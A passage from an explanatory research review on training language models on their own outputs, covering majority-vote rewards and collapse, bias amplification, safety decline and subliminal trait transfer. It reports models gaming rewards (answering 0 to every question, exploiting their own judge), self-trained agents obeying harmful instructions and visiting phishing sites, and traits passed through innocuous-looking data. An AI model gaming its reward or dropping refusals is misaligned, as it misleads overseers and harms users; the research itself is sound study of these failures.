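This is the odds formula for an outside filter, except that the multiplier favors the most common answer instead of answers that pass a test. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 62.5% rises to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. A real training step makes only part of that gain, but p still converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same and every step makes some minimum amount of progress. All other final answers disappear, while the lines of reasoning that lead to the most common answer keep their relative proportions.

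The proof measures the penalty from the current model at each step. A penalty tied to the starting model would cap the answer in this example at 82%, but only because β is so large. With a more typical β, such as 0.001, the limit is almost 100%.

He and colleagues tested the theorem on four MATH problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answers started with shares of 7% to 15% and reached at least 98.5% after 50 steps, so an answer can take over without starting with a majority. With fewer samples, chance matters more. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less common answer wins a vote among eight samples about 29% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins.

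Sharpening can raise accuracy and amplify a bias at the same time. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on 60 questions out of 100, and its mistakes are scattered. On each of the other 40, it is right 20% of the time and gives one wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 50%. After full sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, so it is right on all 60 questions and wrong on all 40. Accuracy rises to 60%, but the repeated wrong answers double from 20% of all answers to 40%.

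Training on single problems showed the same tendency. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, separately on each of 25 MATH problems, rewarding answers to which the model gave a high average log-probability. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely token. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

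### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared majority-vote rewards with rewards for matching the true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers per problem, and tested it on problems from other competitions. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers.

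The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training on true answers kept improving the model, and its final accuracy was high enough that the earlier peak was only about 75% of it. The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so the model's answers had become more consistent but less often correct. Longer training on one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

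He et al. found this rise and fall with five internal rewards when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

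The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority vote and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer 0.003%. The two rewards based on average entropy or log-probability encouraged repetition, because a long run of predictable text improves the average. These faults come from the reward formulas, so they can appear even in a model that didn't have them before.

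### One answer to every question

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the collapse. If the most common answer to each question stayed the same, accuracy on the training questions would move toward the share of questions on which that answer is right, then level off. Accuracy can end up below that share only if some of the most common answers change.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report an extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards, and the model eventually gave the final answer 0 to every question. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its samples agreed, so this answer earned the full reward.

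*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A model trained by majority vote simplified a fraction, correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142, and then answered 0.

Zero was probably not the most common first answer to these questions. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Giving the same answer to every question guarantees agreement, and it may be easier to learn than a consistent answer to each one. Majority vote can therefore create a new bias as well as amplify an old one. The reasoning was still sound in both cases, so reading it alone would not have revealed the fault.

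Training on multiple-choice questions can produce the same kind of bias. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 questions with ten options each, and the model came to answer most of the questions with the same letter.

### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, with its true answers, and stopped when accuracy on that portion peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at about the same step, so a small labelled set was enough. This method does use an outside check, but only to decide when to stop.

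Another remedy is to fix the labels before training. When Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's majority votes as labels throughout, training was much more stable and the results were about as good. The model could no longer earn rewards by changing its vote to 0. But any wrong votes by the starting model would remain in the labels, so this method is better at preventing new biases than at correcting existing ones.

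Training on easier questions also helped. Using only the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes through the data and did about as well as training on the whole set with true answers. Selecting questions by the consistency of the starting model's answers worked as well as selecting them by true accuracy. But answers can also be consistent because of a systematic mistake, so this method could favour questions the model consistently gets wrong.

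Zhang and colleagues took the votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH and on AMC, a mathematics competition, after training on either MATH or the harder DAPO problems.

| Reward | MATH test, trained on MATH | AMC, trained on MATH | MATH test, trained on DAPO | AMC, trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 21.1 | 71.2 | 21.1 |
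| True answers | 78.6 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 52.9 |
| Majority vote | 77.4 | 45.3 | 73.4 | 40.8 |
| Entropy | 77.0 | 47.4 | 76.6 | 43.4 |
| Self-certainty | 71.6 | 38.9 | 68.4 | 35.4 |
| Votes from a slow teacher | 78.0 | 45.9 | 77.8 | 48.5 |

When trained on MATH, the slow-teacher version was barely better than ordinary majority vote. When trained on DAPO, it scored 4.4 points higher on the MATH test and 7.7 points higher on AMC, probably because ordinary voting collapsed there. In another version, a larger model rephrased each question, and the majority answer to one wording became the label for the other. That version was stable when trained on MATH but collapsed on DAPO too.

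Part of the improvement may come from learning to present answers properly. The starting model solved 71.2% of the MATH problems but only 26.2% of GSM8K's much easier ones. Majority-vote training on MATH raised the GSM8K score to 90.1%. The model could already solve competition problems, so this gain is probably too large to come from learning arithmetic alone.

### Small datasets and wrong majorities

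Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeated runs, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

Majority vote is safer for adapting a model to a small test set than for training on a large dataset. When there are few questions, the model's samples for each one soon agree. Every sample then earns the same reward, so none is above average and the updates largely stop. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. On 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, and the model also improved on AIME problems it hadn't trained on.

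Training can help even when the majority answer is wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was initially wrong and usually led by a clear margin. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC rose and the model didn't collapse. In a smaller test, training on any one of six problems, with mostly wrong rewards, corrected the model's answers to two other problems.

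Rahman and colleagues tested a similar error by replacing some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which were probably rare in its training data.

Training on wrong majority answers therefore doesn't always spread errors to other questions. The model may learn a useful format or give its preferred answer more consistently, which helps wherever that answer is right. But the model still became nearly certain to give the wrong answers on the 32 training problems. The improved test scores don't show whether the same mistakes became more common on similar questions.

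### Which models can train this way

The starting model makes a large difference. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra mathematical training improved with majority-vote training, and self-certainty eventually failed in every case. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, majority-vote training on MATH raised the same model's test score from 39.2% to 46.8%, almost the 47.0% it reached when trained with true answers. The two studies used different training problems, which may explain the conflict.

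Better preparation can help a weak model. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, after which it improved substantially with majority vote. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The more successful models more often gave reasoning that supported their final answers. The variety of a model's answers didn't predict success well.

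He et al. use the time until collapse to estimate how well a model is likely to respond to reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy, which compares the votes' rewards with those based on true answers, falls below 1%. Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training on true answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs on all seven models. Calculating reward accuracy requires true answers, although He et al. say that the measure doesn't need them. Seven models are also too few to show how well the measure would predict results for other families.

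### How much exploration is enough

Another way to prevent collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang use the word exploration for any part of the reward or the loss that keeps a model's probability spread over many answers. They analysed a single question with n possible answers. In their simplest model, training changes the score behind answer i at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and c is the strength of exploration. The first part raises answers that are more common than average, and the second pulls every answer toward an equal share.

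If c is below 1/n, training almost always collapses to the answer that was most common at the start. If c is above n/[4(n − 1)], every answer ends up equally likely. With ten answers, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.278. Between them, the result depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer starts at 30% and the others are equally likely, c has to exceed 0.233 to prevent collapse. If the leading answer has already reached 50%, c has to exceed 0.278, so collapse is easier to prevent early.

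This kind of exploration, however strong, can't correct a wrong majority. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to become equally likely. Training would then treat the two identically, so they would stay equally likely. Hwang and Hwang prove that training preserves the order of the answers whenever the reward and the exploration treat all answers alike. Changing the order requires information that distinguishes right from wrong, such as an outside check.

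One practical way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus for rare answers. If k of G samples share an answer, each earns an extra c · ln(G/k). If seven of eight samples give the leading answer and one gives another, the lone sample earns 2.08c and each of the seven earns 1 + 0.13c. The lone sample earns more when c exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.51.

The required size of the bonus also depends on when developers add it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A bonus added after this division has to be two to three times as large as one added before it.

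Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH problems, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed to a single answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 1.9%, while adding the same bonus after the division left 62–77% collapsed.

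The bonus prevented collapse but limited the gain in pass@1, the chance that a single sample was right. Pass@1 was 35.4% before training. It rose to 36.5% with the bonus and to 48.1% without it, which is close to the 50% that full sharpening would give on this set. Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, was higher with the bonus, at 71.0% compared with 56.1% without it.

The better choice therefore depends on whether something will later select among the samples. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning picked one of 32 samples, accuracy was 52.6% after plain majority-vote training, 56.9% after training with the exploration bonus, and 60.3% for the model before this training. Exploration kept more right answers available than plain majority-vote training did, but not enough to match the original model with this selector. The experiment covered one model on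 problems selected to be difficult for majority vote, so the losses in accuracy could be smaller elsewhere.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A model can also judge each answer directly instead of counting how often that answer appears. This should work best when checking is much easier than solving. In the puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7. Finding 3 × 5 + 7 takes some search, but checking it takes only two steps of arithmetic. Checking can therefore favor a right answer the model rarely gives over a wrong one it gives often.

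He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then used a second prompt to judge whether it was correct, and this verdict was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than with a confidence reward. After about 200 steps, the reward became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own judge, but the reward's accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

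The ability to follow instructions mattered. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two judging prompts. The version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on the task being easier to check than to solve. But the model still does the checking, so a mistake in its arithmetic could affect both the solution and the check. Running the calculation in a program would avoid that. Checking also has less of an advantage over solving when both require the same knowledge. A model that has learned a false date will probably approve it, and a model that relies on a stereotype to answer a question may rely on it again when checking the answer.

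## Which biases have been measured to grow?

A model that relies on a stereotype when checking its answers is unlikely to remove that stereotype from its training data. The stereotype won't necessarily grow, because training on unchecked samples doesn't by itself change how often a habit appears on average. Whether a bias grows therefore has to be measured, and researchers have done this for gender and occupation, political lean, toxic text and a few implanted personality traits. They have also tracked how often self-trained models respond safely to harmful requests.

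### Gender and occupation in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the current model wrote a new set of biographies, which replaced the previous training set. They did not select the better biographies at any step.

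The model generated text in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it saw three real biographies and wrote a new one for a given profession. The researchers also compared two training methods. Recursive runs started each round from the previous round's weights, while iterative runs restarted each round from the same earlier model, so only the text carried over.

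To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies from outside the training set and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession c, the gap is

g_c = (share of men's biographies recognised) − (share of women's biographies recognised)

The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps g_c across all 28 professions, √[(1/28) Σ g_c²], in percentage points. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, but gives the largest gaps the most weight. In the table, round 0 is the model trained on the human biographies, and the last row is a control model that kept training on them.

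| Training text | Weights | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | continued | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot | continued | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded | restarted | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot | restarted | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
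| Human biographies | continued | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | not tested |

The control provides the best evidence that generated text caused the increase. In every later round, the gap stayed above 13.18 for all four runs on generated text and below it for the control, so extra training on biographies can't explain the rise. The first round of human text did raise the gap by almost three points, from 10.32 before the model had trained on any biographies.

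### Did the bias grow before the model got worse?

Proskurina and colleagues use the term fairness collapse for bias that grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The seeded recursive run only partly supports this order. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the five rounds. The largest increase in the gap, from 15.90 to 20.37, came after the MMLU score had dropped by 6.6 points.

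The control's MMLU score fell almost as far, to 34.6% after four further rounds, compared with 33.8% for the seeded recursive run. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from repeated training on short biographies, regardless of their source. This makes the comparison of gender gaps more convincing, because two models with similar losses in general ability had gaps of 12.57 and 20.37. But it also makes the fall in MMLU a poor measure of the damage done by generated text.

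The few-shot run with restarts is a better example of bias growing while a model still performs well. By round 4, its gap had risen to 19.66, but its accuracy at recognising professions had also risen, from 80.1% at the start to 83.4%, and its MMLU score had fallen by only 2.7 points.

Perplexity is less informative here because Proskurina and colleagues measured it on the text used for training in each round, which doesn't show whether the model got better at predicting new human writing. In the seeded recursive run, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but a model's own text is easy for it to predict. In the control, repeated training on the same human text also lowered perplexity, to 12.01.

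In the few-shot recursive run, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell almost to its starting value. The fall probably reflects general failure of the model more than a correction of the bias. By round 5, the MMLU score was 24.6%, about what random guessing would give, and accuracy on professions had dropped to 71.7%. A model that always chooses the same profession from a pair, whatever the biography says, treats men and women equally, which may be why the gap for attorneys fell from 43.8 points to 0.2 in three rounds. Over the whole run, however, the gap for teachers grew from less than one point to 25, in favour of women.

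### Which professions changed

In the seeded recursive run, the gap grew in 20 of the 28 professions, shrank in seven and stayed at zero in one. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squared gaps. The gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points for attorneys, and the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points for nurses. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen only from 13.0 to 15.6.

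The wrong answer offered for attorneys was paralegal, and for nurses it was physician. The model had therefore become much more likely to mistake an attorney for a paralegal if the attorney was a woman, and a nurse for a physician if the nurse was a man. Both changes follow a familiar stereotype, but some others look more like noise. The gap for fashion and art models, for example, went from 21.4 points in favour of women in round 4 to 23.6 points in favour of men in round 5. The results have no error bars, so small changes in the overall gap may not mean much.

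Other measures of bias gave weaker or mixed evidence. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. In the seeded recursive run, the rate rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities of stereotypes across groups, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The control wasn't tested on either benchmark, so continued training might explain part of the SoFA result.

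A final measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies. The difference grew from 0.093 to 0.106 in the seeded recursive run, but also grew to 0.103 in the control. Therefore only the gap in recognising professions can be linked to generated text with much confidence, and that evidence comes from one small model and English biographies.

### When a feedback loop stays stable

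Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far bias can grow when models and people both add to the training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. All of them join a growing pool, on which the next model trains. Suppose the average bias of each model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most δ. Then it never differs from the bias of the human data by more than

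[(m + k)/m] · δ

A simplified calculation shows where this limit comes from. Let b be the model's extra bias, compared with the human data, once the loop has settled. A share k/(m + k) of the training data carries that extra bias, and training adds another δ, so

b = [k/(m + k)] · b + δ

Solving for b gives a limit of 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%. Without any new human examples, there is no limit.

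The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who can't be told apart from the pictures. A model that always gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses, so it is right 67% of the time but raises the share of nurses in its labels to 100%. A model that samples its labels in the original proportions keeps that share at two thirds but is right only 56% of the time. Always choosing the most likely label therefore increases both accuracy and bias, as sharpening does.

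The experiments tested the theory on images and text. In the runs shown below, the current model supplied 80% of the new examples in each round. Nucleus sampling draws from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so it stays fairly close to ordinary sampling. Beam search looks for the most probable text.

| Output and measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
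| Image labels: people labelled female in activities with a female majority | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Text from nucleus sampling: toxic outputs | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Text from beam search: toxic outputs | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Text from nucleus sampling: quotation marks per output | not given | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Text from beam search: quotation marks per output | not given | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Most of the gender bias in the image labels appeared before the loop began. The first model, trained only on human labels, raised the share of people labelled female by 20 points, and sixteen rounds of feedback added another seven. In activities with a male majority, the labels became more male, so the loop exaggerated both stereotypes. With δ at 20 points, the theoretical upper bound on the rise is 100 points, which no change in a percentage could exceed anyway.

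Feedback can also make an unwanted trait rarer. The first beam-search model's text was less toxic than the human data, and later models' text was even less toxic. But beam search also made the text more repetitive, as measured by counting quotation marks. This increase exceeded the limit predicted from the first model's δ. The theory assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, but this isn't guaranteed for beam search.

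The loop stayed stable when δ was small. In a dataset of small pictures, half of them showing dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing.

Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search behave more like sampling by training the text model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per output instead of 5.7. But the first model's perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599, so this would be a poor remedy in practice.

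Self-training often adds no new human answers after the first round, so m is zero and the formula sets no limit. Sampling at the model's own probabilities keeps δ small, while low temperatures, majority votes and rankings increase it. The gender study sampled its biographies at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely words and may have contributed to the rise. An outside check can substitute for new human data, but only for faults it detects.

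### Political lean

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured political lean in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from outlets rated left, centre and right. In each of ten further rounds, they split every article into blocks of 64 tokens, used the current model to generate a continuation of each block, and trained the next model on those continuations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same outlets labelled the lean of each generated article.

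A model that matched the balanced training set would produce right-leaning articles about a third of the time. The original GPT-2 did so 46.8% of the time, and fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised this to 53.7%. Self-training without any countermeasure raised the share to 67.6% by the sixth generated round, after which it levelled off. Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round instead reduced the bias from 53.7% to 41.9% after ten rounds, and keeping all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%.

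The generation method may explain part of the growth. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically to make the experiment easier to repeat, so the model always gave the same continuation for the same block. Deterministic methods tend to follow the most likely wording, which Taori and Hashimoto found to be the least stable case.

The poor quality of the generated text also makes its political lean hard to judge. When given an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the first fine-tuned model kept repeating "We're going to keep the families together". By the tenth round, most of the text was incoherent. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its labels are less reliable on such text. Still, the researchers' own reading of this article supports a real shift to the right. The first model's version replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants", and the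 fourth generated round praised Trump as "a man of action".

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with centre-leaning articles only. The share of centre-leaning output grew from 72.9% to 88.2%, and keeping some of the real articles didn't prevent the rise. They conclude in the published abstract that bias amplification can persist when model collapse has been prevented. In an earlier abstract, they had said that keeping real or earlier data effectively reduced both problems.

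This experiment is weak evidence that real data doesn't help, because all the real articles leaned toward the centre. A model that matched them perfectly would write only centre-leaning articles, so the model was moving closer to the real data. Real data can pull a model only toward the balance in that data, so if the balance is wrong, adding more of the data can increase the bias.

The researchers also argue that the changes in political lean and text quality have different causes. Out of 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, 3,243 had weights that changed along with political lean, and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated, which fits their argument. But these correlations don't show that any of the neurons caused either change.

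Political lean does not usually grow either. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of 20 models on tweets by US senators, varying the left-leaning share of the human tweets from 0% to 100%. Each round started from a fresh model with 1 to 2 billion parameters and added both new human tweets and generated ones to the pool. Another language model rated the political lean of the output.

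Strongly left- or right-leaning data led to more moderate output. Moderately left-leaning data led to output further to the left, and moderately right-leaning data led to left-leaning output. A single pull toward a point somewhat left of centre would produce all of these results, and would be consistent with iterated learning, in which a chain drifts toward the learner's own assumptions. Kovač and colleagues found that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, while the proportions of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same.

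So self-training does not always amplify political bias. GPT-2 moved to the right on balanced news, while the newer models usually became more moderate on tweets. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the model, the data and how the text was generated.

### Traits that mostly persist or fade

The broadest test, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), found little growth without a preference signal. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers implanted seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, hopelessness and contempt for humanity, in Qwen and Llama models. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose by at least 15 points from the fourth round onward.

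In the supervised runs, each round restarted from the initial model and trained it on the previous round's output. Amplification appeared in only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents as training data, and it was also rare and fragile in trials that used answers to personal dilemmas. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth round. None of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth in optimism, while five of ten reproduced a case of growing sycophancy. When the researchers also retrained the model in which they had first implanted the trait, no repeat reproduced the growth.

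Larger training sets made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 generated answers per round, a mystical tone stayed at about the same strength, in some runs for at least 20 rounds. This is the expected result when a model copies its own answers without selecting among them. When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated. One superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice.

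Preference training with DPO, by contrast, made traits grow under a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale, while the text often remained fairly coherent. Each training pair had the latest model's answer as the better one and the initial model's as the worse one, and each round continued from the last round's weights. Restarting from the initial model each round removed nearly all of this growth.

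The DPO setup makes growth likely because it rewards whatever distinguishes the current model from the original, and the implanted trait is the main difference. Roe and colleagues intended this setup to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. The DPO version of Re-ReST has less of this problem because its pairs depend on which answer passed the check. A trait would grow only if it were more common among passing answers, as in the odds calculation for filters.

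These results don't directly contradict the study of biographies. The overall gap in that study rose by about 6 points, and a change of that size on the trait scale would not have counted as amplification. The implanted traits were also strong and new to the model, whereas the model already had gender stereotypes. A small change in an existing stereotype may matter in hiring even if an experiment designed to find runaway growth would not detect it.

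### Safety after self-training

Self-trained models can also become less safe even when their training data contains nothing harmful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after self-training. Some were general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a single model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Another was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained with AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks.

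Safety declined in every model from both methods. The Absolute-Zero models gave fewer safe responses on HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. The coding versions also refused fewer requests for malicious programs, and the AgentGen model did worse on a safety test for agents. To see when the decline occurred, Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute-Zero training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually.

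SEAgent is a computer-use agent that chooses harder practice tasks as it improves. Before self-training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out those instructions and clicked on the sites. It also showed unsafe intentions more often in most risk categories.

Additional safety training raised one self-trained 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

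### Did the model's own data cause the decline?

These comparisons show that safety fell during self-training, but not that self-generated data caused the drop. Fine-tuning on harmless examples from other sources can also weaken refusals. A useful control would train the same starting model for the same number of steps on similar coding tasks written by people. If safety fell just as far, the cause would be fine-tuning on code, whoever wrote it. Shao and colleagues didn't include such a control for the models they tested.

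A model's own data may even be safer to train on than a larger model's. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a Llama model lost far more performance on other tasks, including two safety tests, when it trained on a larger model's answers than when it trained on its own fresh samples. Most of those tasks were unrelated to safety, so the comparison doesn't settle the question, but the result makes it hard to blame self-generated data in particular.

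Greater ability could also explain part of the decline. Several of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests, so some of their safe responses may have been failures to give a useful answer. As a model learns to solve tasks, it may also become more capable of carrying out harmful ones. This would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that training had removed a refusal habit. The explanation fits Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct less well, because that model had already been trained to refuse.

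Selecting among a model's own samples can reduce refusals without any fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the best way to combine several calls to Qwen2.5-72B on coding tasks. The best arrangement wrote three solutions independently and used another call to choose among them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, the final call selected a program that fully communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

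Repeated attempts can explain most of that fall. If each of three independent attempts has a 36.3% chance of ending in a refusal, all three will do so only 4.8% of the time. Selecting any working program over a refusal would therefore leave refusals in about 5% of cases. The same thing could happen when developers build a self-training set by sampling several answers and keeping the most complete one. The next model would then learn from a set with few refusals. Developers could prevent this by filtering out harmful content, but not by testing whether code works.

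### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data does not always reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", then continues lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trains on the numbers alone. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats.

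Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B. The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a starting model, which suggests that the numbers contain small statistical traces that affect only a model with similar weights, rather than a code that any reader could learn.

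A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy with weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On some set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

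ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over, but it shows how training on numbers could affect answers about animals. The calculation requires Δ to be small, so it wouldn't apply if the two models started from unrelated weights.

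It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If this is right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. It is hard to tell whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because, as the paper notes, OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

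For self-training, the risk depends on how much the model that writes the data (the teacher) differs from the model that learns from it (the student). If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the two start out identical (Δ = 0), so there is no difference to pass on. They differ when developers train the original model on a later model's output, or when a prompt changes how the model writes and developers then remove that prompt from the training examples.

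Re-ReST meets these conditions because its reflector is a separately fine-tuned copy of the agent's base model and the agent never sees the reflector's prompt. A trait the reflector picked up could in principle reach the agent through corrections that pass every test and look harmless to a human reader. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

Filtering out examples that show signs of a trait offers little protection, because the individual examples may show none. Using a reflector built on an unrelated model should prevent the trait from spreading this way, but it would make the data more off-policy and introduce that model's own tendencies. Developers can also test the trained agent directly for traits that the training data never mentions, but they need to know which traits to look for, and testing the agent on the task it was trained for would not reveal them.

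## When has a model's own data reduced a bias?

A model's own data can reduce a bias if developers help the model write better answers than it normally would. They can add a written principle to the prompt, ask the model to criticise a draft first, or remove a misleading hint. They then train the model to give the improved answer to the original prompt. The models whose biases grew had mostly trained on text they wrote without such help.

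### The same question with and without a hint

Suppose a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and asks what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. A sycophantic model picks A. The same model picks B if the prompt contains only the question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use this example to explain their method, which attaches the answer B to the prompt that contains the user's opinion and fine-tunes the model on the result. The loss is

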